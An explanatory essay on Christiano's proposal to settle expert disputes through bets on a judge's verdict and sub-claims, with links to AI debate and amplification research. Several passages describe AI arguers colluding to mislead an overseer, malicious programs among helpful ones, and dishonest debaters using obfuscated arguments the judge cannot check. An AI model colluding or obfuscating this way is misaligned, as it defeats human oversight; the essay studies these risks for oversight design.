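# Christiano's "Of arguments and wagers": settling disagreements with sub-claims and bets

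## Betting on what a judge would conclude

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) is a short essay about how one person can settle a dispute between two others who know far more than she does. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), proposes that the two bet on the opinion she would reach if she heard them out. If their bets agree on a figure, she can adopt it without hearing them. If they disagree by enough, their bets pay for the time she spends hearing them.

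Christiano wrote the essay in 2014 and republished it in January 2020 on the blog ai-alignment.com and the forum LessWrong. There is also a copy on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Nearly all of the essay concerns people, but in the last paragraph Christiano says the motive is "a particular exotic application", handing decisions over to very intelligent machines. In that setting, the arguers would have much more time to spare than the human overseer, and the disputes might be far too complex for the overseer to follow.

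The essay's own case is homelier. Alice holds that a higher minimum wage is a cheap way to reduce poverty, Bob holds that it isn't, and both care what Judy thinks. Judy is the judge. With the arguers' background and as many hours as they have spent, she could listen to everything and make up her own mind. She has neither, and she may not even understand the considerations that matter most. Christiano starts with a milder version of her trouble, in which she could reach a sound opinion given long enough and would like to avoid spending the time. (For the harder version Alice and Bob also bet on the smaller claims that make up their arguments.)

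### The single bet

In the simplest version, Judy offers each arguer an even bet. She pays the arguer $100 if she ends up on their side and collects $100 if she doesn't. If either arguer declines, she treats the matter as settled and doesn't hear the arguments. If both accept, she listens and gives her verdict. The bets are on her verdict, not on how minimum wages affect poverty, so the winners can collect without waiting for economists to agree.

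If Bob refuses a bet at even money, Judy learns only that he thinks he will probably lose. To get a number, she needs odds, which are what you risk against what you stand to win, and which imply a probability. Someone who risks $2 to win $1 breaks even over many such bets if she wins two times in three. If she takes the bet gladly, she presumably thinks her chance is at least that good. So Judy can look for the worst terms each arguer will accept. Suppose Alice will risk at most $2 to win $1, and Bob will risk at most $1 to win $2. Both sets of terms imply that Alice has a two-thirds chance of winning. These are the market-clearing odds, and Judy can adopt two-thirds as the probability that Alice would have convinced her.

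But both of them may be happy to risk 2 to win 1. They can't both have a two-thirds chance of winning, so Judy can take the other side of both bets and come out ahead whatever happens, which traders call arbitrage.

Suppose Alice gives herself a probability *a* of winning, and Bob gives himself *b*. Each bet works like a ticket that pays $1 if its holder wins the verdict, so Alice will pay up to *a* dollars for hers and Bob up to *b* dollars for his. If Judy sells both tickets at those prices, she takes in *a* + *b* dollars and pays out exactly $1 whichever way she decides. Her profit is therefore *a* + *b* − 1 for every dollar of payout. It must not depend on the verdict, because a judge who earned more by siding with Bob would have a reason to favor him.

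Suppose hearing the case takes Judy an hour, and her hour is worth $60. If each arguer gives themselves a two-thirds chance of winning, her margin is a third of the payout, so the payout has to be $180. Each arguer risks $120 to win $60. Judy collects $120 from the loser, pays $60 to the winner and keeps $60. If each arguer gives themselves a 60% chance, her margin is only a fifth of the payout, so the payout has to be $300. Each arguer then risks $180 to win $120, and Judy again keeps $60.

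| Chance each arguer claims | Judy's margin per $1 of payout | Each risks | To win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.10 | $330 | $270 |
| 60% | $0.20 | $180 | $120 |
| 66.7% | $0.33 | $120 | $60 |
| 75% | $0.50 | $90 | $30 |
| 90% | $0.80 | $67.50 | $7.50 |

The narrower the disagreement, the more money it takes to get Judy to consider it. This seems right, because if each arguer claims a 55% chance, Judy already knows that Alice's chance is between 45% and 55%, and she has little reason to spend an hour narrowing it further.

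Judy starts with small stakes and raises them, because small bets reveal almost nothing about what the arguers believe. Each arguer wants to persuade her and will pay something to do so. In Christiano's example, Alice bets ten cents against one cent, terms that break even only if she has a 91% chance of winning, and she would probably do so whatever she believed. If she privately thinks her chance is even, the bet costs her four and a half cents on average. With a payout of $300, the same odds would cost her about $123. As the stakes rise, either the two arguers' odds converge or the gap between them grows large enough to pay for an hour of Judy's time, in which case she takes both bets and hears the arguments. A lobbyist with millions of dollars riding on Judy's opinion might still be willing to lose the $123. Judy would then hear a case that honest odds might have settled, but the lobbyist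 would pay for her time.

### Talking it out first

In the earlier case, where Alice and Bob each claim 60%, they are certain to lose $60 to Judy between them. Their estimates add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong. If the truth is an even chance, each of them wins $120 half the time and loses $180 half the time, for an average loss of $30. If a labour economist would charge $20 for an opinion that both would accept, splitting the fee would cost them $10 each. Christiano lists other ways to avoid the expense of a hearing: they could do more research themselves, ask Judy's friends, or pay for a few minutes of her opinion on the one issue that matters most.

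It is less clear who should pay for this. Alice expects to break even in front of Judy, but she puts Bob's chance at 40% and expects him to lose $60 on average. Bob expects the reverse. Each would be glad for the other to learn better but sees little need to learn anything personally. A deal is possible because the two are certain to lose money between them in front of Judy, so any cheaper way of settling the matter would leave them something to divide.

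Two people who bet directly with each other keep that surplus. The GreaterWrong post *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* gives an example in which Alice puts the chance of X at 20% and Bob puts it at 40%. Alice bets $100 that X won't happen against Bob's $42.86 that it will, and each expects to gain $14.29. If they each bet with Judy instead, and she offered only break-even terms on the same payout, she would keep both gains, a total of $28.57.

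### Objections

The bets may track persuasiveness rather than truth. If Bob could persuade Judy of something false, both arguers may well know it, and the odds will favour Bob before he has argued anything. The single bet doesn't fix this. It gives Judy the opinion she would reach after a full hearing, with less effort, so she is no worse off for skipping a hearing in which Bob would have fooled her.

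How reassuring that is depends on how well full hearings work. Debaters can certainly be skilled at winning apart from the merits of their case. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) matched every pair of AI debaters, had each argue both sides, and rated each one's ability to win over a judge. It also found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which is more encouraging, at least where those beliefs are sound. There is also some evidence that hearing an opposing side helps the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after they heard two sides argue and worse after they heard a single adviser. Their Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better, went from 0.272 to 0.231 with two sides and from 0.266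 to 0.335 with one. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the judges who heard both sides ended only a little better than that.

The scheme assumes that the arguers really are opposed. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it pointed out that on anything more complicated than a yes/no question, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano conceded most of the point. The scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, but when there are more possible answers than experts, it is less likely that any of them will do so by chance. In general, Christiano wrote, "you are banking on there being some density of experts" who argue for the truth for its own sake.

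The same commenter doubted that the odds would mean anything, since they depend on which arguer can better tolerate risk, which mostly depends on who is richer. Christiano answered that the method works as long as one of them will risk a sum equal to the value of Judy's time. If everyone who expects her to accept a claim would together risk less than that, it fails, unless she gives the arguers a budget of minutes of her attention to bet with.

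The formula suggests that the bar for challenging Bob is somewhat higher than Christiano's reply implies. Suppose Alice gives herself a 60% chance and can risk only $90. She can't cover Judy's $60 hour until Bob claims 80%, which is twice the chance she thinks he has. With $360, she can force a hearing once he claims 50%. With just $60, she can challenge him only if he claims to be certain. So a rich Bob can overstate his chances by an amount that depends on how much Alice can risk. The objection still holds in this weaker form, at least while the bets are in dollars.

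Another commenter, lionhearted (Sebastian Marshall), raised the problem of adverse selection, which is that people willing to bet against you are more likely to know something you don't. Lionhearted would not lay 80:1 even when 99% sure. Risking $80 to win $1 gains 19 cents on average if you have a 99% chance of being right, but loses 62 cents at 98%. Lionhearted reckoned that when a thoughtful opponent is putting up real money, the chance of having made an error is probably above 1 in 50. Lionhearted would accept a smaller margin if the bets took little time to prepare, the bankroll was large and there were enough bets for luck to even out.

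This caution mostly helps Judy. If Alice lowers her figure because Bob is willing to bet, and Bob lowers his because Alice is, their odds move towards each other and Judy gets her number without a hearing. But they can be too cautious. If each will bet only as if their chance of winning were 40%, then *a* + *b* is less than 1, so Judy has nothing to arbitrage and learns only that Alice's chance is between 40% and 60%.

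### Whether arguers know their chances

The single bet saves time only if informed people tend to agree on who would win. The best test with humans comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments that assign sides at random. After 15 minutes' preparation, the debaters estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the parallel debates, excluding their own. Those proposing the motion gave estimates about 6 percentage points higher than those opposing it. After an hour of debate the gap was about 8 points, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. At two of the tournaments the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros, and the larger prize did not remove the bias.

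That gap is *a* + *b* − 1. If it is 6 points, Judy would need a payout of $1,000 to cover her hour, and each arguer would have to risk about $500. Few would bother, so Judy would rarely have to judge and would be left with odds that nearly agree. But the question left out the debaters' confidence in their own speaking, so the gap is probably wider between two people arguing their own case.

Lawyers do worse on some measures. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American litigators for their minimum goal in a real case and their chance of reaching it. The average estimate was 64%, but only 57% of the lawyers reached their goal. Experience made no difference. Bias toward one's own side also sets in quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue a mock Supreme Court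 appeal on randomly assigned sides. Within 40 minutes of getting their roles, over half of the students representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under a fifth of those representing the respondent. Reminding students to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect.

Language models, the arguers most relevant to Christiano's motive, look much more overconfident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models, each of which privately rated its chance of winning as the debate went on. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to 100%, whether or not the AI jury picked the right winner. The average rating began at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. Prasad and Nguyen give a figure of about 65% for human debaters. In 61.7% of the debates, both models claimed at least a 75%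 chance of winning. Models grew more confident as they argued even when Prasad and Nguyen told them their chance was 50%.

Newer work also finds overconfidence on single tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some AI agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Having produced the answer themselves may be part of the cause. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

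These results cast some doubt on settling disagreements by discussion, because argument alone doesn't seem to bring the two sides' odds closer together. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), AI agents' confidence after a second round of debate had a correlation of 0.69 with their confidence in the first round and only 0.10 with being right. Models in *CRAwDAD* (2025) that stuck to an answer under criticism lost no confidence in it, though their instructions told them to be confident. Yet the same debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. Most of Christiano's suggestions, such as doing research or asking an outside expert, bring in new evidence, which these experiments did not test.

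It may be possible to remove some of the bias. Prasad and Nguyen got more modest estimates by prompting models to criticise their own case, and Kaddour and colleagues got their best-calibrated estimates by telling agents to look for bugs. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to train debaters to state confidence that matches their accuracy. Results with people are mixed. Spamann cites a 1997 experiment in which writing down the weaknesses of one's own case removed the bias. But when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked some lawyers for reasons they might fail, those lawyers were, on average, exactly as confident as the rest.

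If nothing corrected it, overconfidence on both sides would bring Judy more disputes than she has time to hear. If models bet according to the confidence they state, then at their opening average of 72.9% each side needs to risk only about $95 to buy an hour of her time, and by the last round $75 would be enough. In three out of five debates, stakes of $90 or less would have led to a hearing. The arguers would pay for Judy's time, but her hours are limited, so she would have to raise her price to keep most disputes away. Prasad and Nguyen's models had no money at stake, and losing some might make them less confident. When the sides are evenly matched, each hearing costs each arguer $30 on average, so one who keeps claiming 73% will eventually run out of money to bet with.

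## Splitting the argument and paying in attention

Judy can learn from the single bet how a full hearing would probably end. But if Alice and Bob still disagree about the odds, she has to hear the whole case, which she may not be able to follow. Christiano's main idea is to let Alice and Bob bet on parts of the argument as well.

Either arguer may make a claim at any time. Alice might summarize what a study of the minimum wage implies, and Bob might answer that the study's analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. His answer is a counterclaim, a rival statement that he thinks represents the evidence better. They now have a smaller dispute over which statement Judy should rely on, and they bet on how she would decide it. As with the single bet, Judy either takes the number on which their odds agree or collects her fee and hears arguments about the study. Those arguments will contain more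 claims, which Alice and Bob can dispute in the same way.

Suppose the odds settle at an 80% chance that Judy would prefer Bob's version. She then knows what she would probably have thought of the study's methods, without hearing about them. If she would give Alice's side of the main question a 70% chance with the study and a 40% chance without it, the weighted average is 46%. With a dozen such numbers, she can weigh an argument whose parts she could not have judged directly.

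### What a claim means

Judy asks which of the two statements would be the more helpful summary within the argument where they came up, not whether a claim is true in isolation. This is sometimes a question of fact and sometimes a judgement call. Alice and Bob could even bet on which wording better captures the nuances.

Judy may use anything she has learned along the way, but she has to read the words of the claim as she would have at the start. Christiano's example is the claim "The ellipsoid algorithm is efficient." The algorithm solves a class of optimisation problems and is slow in practice. Computer scientists still call it efficient because its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If Judy would have taken "efficient" to mean fast, Bob can't win by explaining the technical sense once the hearing has started.

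For most claims, Judy never hears the arguments and sees only a sentence and its odds. Without this rule, the odds could mislead her by referring to a meaning of the sentence that she could learn only at a hearing. With the rule, Bob does better to write that the algorithm runs in polynomial time but slowly in practice. If he doesn't, Alice can offer that as her counterclaim. The rule gives less guidance when Judy has no prior understanding of a term, which must happen often when she knows little about the subject. The arguers would then presumably have to define the term in the claim itself.

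### Counting trees

Christiano illustrates the method with a dispute over the number of trees in North America. Alice and Bob are both experts, and Judy knows nothing about the subject.

The easy case is when Alice and Bob both know all the facts and one of them lies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 550 billion trees and Bob claims 650 billion. They start by giving figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. Bob's three figures have to add up to 650 billion, so at least one is too high, and Alice knows which. If it is the one for the United States, she bets on her own figure. If Bob bets against her, they split the country into land east and west of the Mississippi. They keep splitting until they disagree about a single hill, and Judy can settle that by counting the trees.

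This takes only about 31 steps, because the three countries cover about 22 million square kilometres and halving that area 31 times leaves roughly a hectare. Bob can't escape by spreading the lie thinly. His extra 100 billion trees average about 45 per hectare, so he must overstate the count by at least that many on some hectare. Bob knows this too, so he should refuse to bet much at any level, and Judy will probably never have to visit the hill. But Alice needs to know which part contains the error at each division. In later work on AI debate, errors that nobody can locate became a serious problem.

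In *Refereed Learning* (2025), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman proved that a search of this kind works for sums in general. In their protocol, two powerful "provers" help a weak verifier add up a function over 2^*d* points, for any whole number *d*. One prover states the total for all the points and for each half of them. The other picks a half whose stated total is false, if there is one, and they repeat the process on that half. After *d* rounds a single point is left, and the verifier checks it herself. The provers then swap roles. With 31 rounds, the method covers over two billion points, and the verifier looks up only two. The protocol doesn't use bets, and the proof assumes that one of the provers is honest. That prover may have to do a huge amount of work, because each extra round doubles the number of points to add up.

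A similar search can settle disputes about computer programs. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) consider a client who hires several firms to train the same neural network and gets different results. A referee finds the first training step where the firms' results differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ, and redoes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

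For this to work, honest firms must always get identical results. They may not on ordinary hardware, because different chips add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a software library that fixes the order, but it makes a small Llama model around 60% slower to train and run.

Alice and Bob have no such library. In the harder and more realistic case, they have different information. Alice may have worked from satellite images and Bob from survey plots, and neither is lying. Geography may not be the best way to divide the question. They might instead compare the figures that different methods suggest, or estimate how many trees of each type grow on each type of land. Where they can agree on an estimate, Judy uses it. Where they can't, they disagree about probabilities. Alice may think there is a 70% chance that Judy would side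 with her on a given claim, so she expects to lose three such bets in ten. Even an honest expert will lose some bets, so she needs enough in reserve to cover the losses.

### Minutes as money

For long arguments with many claims, Christiano suggests replacing dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. Judy hands out as many points as she has minutes to spend. She hears a dispute if her profit on the bets, in points, is more than the minutes it will take. An arguer who runs out of points can't make more claims or use more of Judy's time.

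The points limit Judy's effort. Each hearing removes points from circulation equal to at least its length, so if she estimates the times correctly, she can't spend more time than she set aside. A rich lobbyist can't buy extra hearings either, unless someone sells him points. Christiano says that points remove some of the problems of dollars but introduce new ones, including luck.

Suppose an arguer makes *N* even bets of *s* points each, on unrelated claims, and has an even chance of winning each. Each bet moves her total up or down by *s*, so its variance is *s*². The variances of independent bets add up, so the total variance is *Ns*² and the standard deviation, the typical size of the swing, is *s*√*N*. For this swing to be no larger than a pool of *P* points, *s* can be at most *P*/√*N*. This gives Christiano's rule that the stake on each of *N* comparable claims should be no more than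 1/√*N* of the total pool.

As an invented example, suppose Judy has 600 minutes and the argument contains 100 claims. The most anyone should stake on one claim is 600 divided by the square root of 100, or 60 points. Suppose also that each claim takes her 20 minutes to judge and each arguer claims a 60% chance of winning. By the formula for Judy's profit, her margin is a fifth of the payout, so the payout has to be 100 points to cover her 20 minutes. Each arguer then risks 60 points to win 40, so the maximum stake is just enough to cover a hearing.

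Judging all 100 claims would take Judy 2,000 minutes. Her pool covers at most 30 hearings, so Alice and Bob have to agree on the odds for the other 70 claims. They have some reason to agree, since they lose 20 points between them for each hearing. But when Prasad and Nguyen tested language models, both models claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in about three debates out of five. If Alice and Bob were like that, around 60 claims would need a hearing, and the points would run out halfway through them.

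Christiano's estimate of the saving is more generous. He compares the pool with the total that the arguers stake on all the claims, which here is 6,000 points, ten times the pool. But the stake on a claim equals the time needed to judge it only if both arguers are certain of winning. At 60% confidence, each of them has to stake three points for every minute of judging, so the time needed to judge everything is only 3.3 times the pool.

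Judy saves more time when claims rest on other claims. Suppose the main question rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and each of these on another ten. Judging all 1,110 claims at 20 minutes each would take Judy 370 hours. Following one dispute from top to bottom would take three hearings, or one hour. A fourth level would increase the time to judge every claim to about 3,700 hours, but would add only 20 minutes to the time to follow one dispute. Christiano therefore expects that the gap can grow exponentially, though Judy gets the full benefit only if the arguers disagree along few branches.

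The square-root rule also leaves quite a lot to luck. If Alice and Bob split the 600 points equally and stake 60 at a time, five straight losses would leave either of them with no points. When every hearing is a toss-up, there is a 1 in 16 chance that one of them loses the first five, and the other could then make claims unchallenged. With stakes of 30, it would take ten straight losses, and the chance would fall to 1 in 512, but those stakes would justify a 20-minute hearing only if both arguers claimed at least 75% confidence. Smaller stakes therefore protect honest arguers from bad luck, but Judy has to leave more of the milder disagreements unheard.

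### Who argues for the truth?

In the easy version of the tree dispute, Alice wants Judy to know the right number. The outcome is less clear if nobody does. Economists have studied the same question for lobbyists and advertisers. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, cite a result that if the parties' statements can be verified and, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, the parties reveal all of it. Without that condition, competition reveals the truth less reliably. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, as Judy is, though it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

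When two people argue opposite sides of a yes/no question, one of them is always arguing for the truth, but on a question like the number of trees, there may be nobody who is. Suppose the truth is 550 billion, Alice wants Judy to believe 700 billion, and Bob wants her to believe 800 billion. Neither of them wants to mention 550 billion. This weakness is behind cousin_it's objection about experts who cooperate against Judy, which cousin_it found especially frightening when the experts are AIs. Christiano added that even a yes/no question doesn't protect Judy if both experts want her to believe "yes".

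The bets don't remove the problem, and in one respect they make it worse. If Bob claims 700 billion, Alice could win points by countering with the true figure. But if she accepts his number, their odds don't differ, Judy never checks, and neither of them loses anything. In a hearing, they would have lost 20 points between them. Avoiding that loss makes it worthwhile for honest arguers to talk out their differences, but dishonest ones can avoid it too by agreeing on a lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) later proposed a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The protocol of Arun and colleagues has the same weakness as the bets, because if every firm returns the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve.

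According to cousin_it, a fix seems to require a way for a non-expert to check a malicious expert's work directly. Most arguments don't end in anything Judy could count, but in the tree example she could demand figures for every hectare and count the trees in one at random. She would catch a lie spread evenly over the continent, but she would miss one confined to 1% of the land 99 times in 100.

A more promising remedy is to have more arguers. The commenter lionhearted suggested that participants put a confidence on each premise and on the strength of each inference, so that anyone who disagreed with a figure could bet against it. Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, a companion note from Christiano's blog, describes ten programs with human-level ability, of which perhaps one or two are helpful and the rest may be malicious. Each gets a budget of points. Any program may propose an action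 and claim that the overseer would approve of it, and any other may challenge the claim and argue the matter out. If the challenge succeeds, the proposer compensates the challenger. One helpful program could therefore block nine harmful ones if it has enough points. If ten programs shared Judy's 600 points equally, the helpful one would have 60, enough for a single hearing on the terms above, and one wrong verdict would leave it unable to argue again. According to the note, collusion also becomes a significant concern if the programs care only about collecting points.

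Even real rivals may withhold information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies that can each reveal only how well their own drug works. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of customers, and if both reveal everything, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone gets 20% while its rival gets 40%, so neither reveals. If each could also publish the facts about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company would gain by changing its choice alone. Counterclaims let Alice attack anything Bob asserts, but in the hard version of the tree dispute she may be unable to refute him because he has the survey data she would need.

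### Missing details

Christiano says that the essay leaves many details unspecified, including how Judy can know in advance how long a hearing will take. She could guess, or the arguers could bet on the time or on whether they can persuade her with a given amount of effort. Christiano doesn't know which would work best. If a hearing estimated at 20 minutes takes 40, Judy isn't compensated for the extra 20. To cover the full time at 60% confidence, each arguer would have had to stake 120 points, twice the limit. The estimate should probably leave out time spent on sub-claims, since Judy collects separately for those.

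Arguments also need not branch like a tree, which Christiano notes without working out the consequences. One estimate of how densely northern forests grow might support the figures for both Canada and Alaska. That saves Judy some work, but the square-root rule no longer holds, because it assumes that the bets are independent. Suppose the 100 claims fall into ten groups of ten, and the claims in each group are either all true or all false. The typical swing is then about 32 times the stake instead of 10 times, and the largest safe stake drops from 60 points to 19. A 20-minute hearing could not take place at that stake, even if both arguers were certain of winning.

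Christiano expects the scheme to work best when Alice and Bob often argue about similar topics. They could then learn from Judy's past verdicts what persuades her, whereas on an unfamiliar topic they would have to guess. Practice may not be enough, though. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed American litigators and found that those with more experience were no better at predicting the results of their cases.

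## What AI debate and amplification share with the scheme

Four years after writing the essay, Christiano co-wrote two papers on how to train AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI model. Irving and colleagues say that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Any likeness to the wagers has to be inferred from the rules of the two methods. In all three, a judge relies on answers to smaller questions that she hasn't checked.

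In debate, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one that has told her the most useful true things, and training rewards the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A side resigns, ending the exchange, when it doubts that another statement would change the judge's mind. Resigning is like turning down Judy's bet, since in both cases the judge learns how she would have decided without having to hear the full argument. In the holiday example, she never hears about the beaches or the weather, but assumes that Alice would have raised a better objection if she had one.

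In amplification, which has no opponent, a person splits a hard question into sub-questions, gives them to copies of the model and combines the answers. The model learns to predict the combined answer, and the improved model then helps with harder questions. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a simple program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. The experiments did not show whether people can split up real questions in this way.

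The judge therefore has a different reason to trust an unchecked answer in each method. With the wagers, the judge trusts it because two opponents are willing to bet at similar odds. In debate, the judge trusts it because an opponent chose to attack something else. In amplification, the answer comes from a separate copy of the model that isn't defending any position on the main question, and the judge relies on that copy's training. Having an opponent can save a lot of work. If Alice claims to have named the best of 1,024 holidays, Bob only has to name a better one, and the judge compares the two. Amplification would have to compare the holidays in pairs, through ten levels.

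### Physics puzzles

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One expert defended the right answer honestly and another defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide.

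Free discussion didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on it. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them. The team therefore wrote rules that resemble Christiano's use of sub-claims. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's argument. They concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge decides whether a claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection than without it, which is close to the essay's test of a helpful summary.

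When a debater concedes an objection, the judge doesn't hear it argued, and the rules tell her to assume she would more likely than not have accepted it. Judy infers the same when Bob turns down an even bet. But a concession is a less reliable signal, because challenging the objection can put the whole debate at stake. If Bob would still have an 80% chance of winning after conceding, he should concede even an objection he has a 70% chance of beating, and the judge will draw the wrong conclusion. A separate bet would let him bet on beating the objection without risking the rest of his case.

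Debaters could also change what they had meant by a claim. To address this, the team let each side question a copy of the other from the moment it made the claim, before it knew where the debate would go. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy. The essay handles the same problem by having Judy read a claim as she would have read it at the start.

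*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes further rules that look even more like betting. To choose the next sub-claim, a debater had to give up a small part of their score. If neither debater was willing to, the debate ended. If both were, one was picked at random to choose. This stopped dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever. Like attention points, the rule discourages people from wasting the judge's time, but unlike a stake, the score given up can't be won back.

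Barnes and Christiano also changed how probabilities are scored. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave more weight to what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score accuracy with a logarithmic rule. When the claim is true, the dishonest debater gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, relative to the honest one. When it is false, the dishonest debater loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. The average loss is 0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.09 nats per question (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm).

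A bet penalizes the same exaggeration. Someone who bets at 99.99% risks $99.99 to win one cent, and loses $1.99 on average if the true chance is 98%. But the bet may never take place, because if the other arguer gives a 2% chance that the claim is false, Judy's margin is only about 2% of the payout. At that margin, a 20-minute hearing would need a payout of about 1,000 points, more than the whole pool of 600 in the earlier example. The difference between 98% and 99.99% hardly matters for a single claim, but a conclusion that needs 100 independent claims to be true has a 13% chance of being true if each claim is 98% likely, and a 99% chance if each is 99.99% likely.

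### A flaw nobody can find

In the tree-counting example, the honest side has to know which part of a false total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest side in a debate often lacks this knowledge. A dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller primes without finding them. The dishonest debater denies this and claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen number and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, they could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable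 time. Under the 2019 rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

The dishonest debater can insist that the honest proof has a mistake somewhere too. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than ruling out factors. They worried more about the physics puzzles because, as far as they could tell, all the ones they studied allowed obfuscated arguments that nobody could distinguish from honest ones.

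The wagers have the same weakness. Suppose Bob's argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. Alice and Bob both give every step a 99.9% chance of being true. Their odds agree, so no bet triggers a hearing. If Judy treats the steps as independent, she multiplies their probabilities and gives the conclusion a 37% chance, even though Alice and Bob both know it is false.

An honest argument would look almost the same to her. If Alice has one with 1,000 steps, she can give each step a 100% chance of being true, but Bob can claim a 0.1% chance that any given step is false. The gap between them is a thousandth of the payout, so paying for a 20-minute hearing would require a payout of 20,000 points, nearly all of it staked by Alice.

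Barnes and Christiano suggest that debaters state conditional probabilities, which assume that the other side's earlier claims are true. If Bob relies on claims A and B, and Alice knows that exactly one is false but not which, she can give A a 50% chance and, assuming A is true, give B a 0% chance. In the 1,000-step argument, she would give the first step 999/1,000, the second 998/999 if the first is true, and so on down to 1/2 for the second-last step and 0 for the last. The product is 0, which is the correct probability that every step is true.

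The bets are hard to settle. Alice's last price implies that step 1,000 is false if the other 999 are true. When Judy checks that step by itself, she will find it true 999 times in 1,000. Alice should then get her stake back, because the mistake must be in an earlier step, but she would have to find the mistake to prove this. Bob can also quote the same prices against Alice's honest argument. Conditional prices therefore let Alice express what she knows without giving Judy a reason to believe her.

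Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, debate can solve any problem that takes a manageable amount of memory, however long the calculation, but their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They think the same problem may limit amplification. The requirement that arguments be small or robust excludes much of what experts know. Someone with long experience may be right to be 90% sure of an answer but have no step-by-step argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

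### One side sets the prices

A 2025 protocol shifted the burden to the person making the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.

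In betting terms, Bob posts a price and Alice may buy or sell. If he says 90% and she says this is too low, she gains 0.1 if the judge finds the claim true and loses 0.9 if not. Bob's payoff is the reverse. If his prices for the sub-claims imply a different price for the main claim than the one he gave earlier, Alice can also profit by predicting the direction of the error. Judy's arbitrage in the essay instead exploits a difference between two people's odds. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can make up for early losses once Bob's errors become clear.

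Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the 1,000-step argument, he can say that exactly one step is false and is equally likely to be any of them. He can then consistently give each step a probability of 99.9% and the conclusion a probability of 0. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't find a price that is badly wrong, and Bob wins. In practice she would have to present only a few sub-claims at a time, because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and ten sub-claims already have 1,024 combinations.

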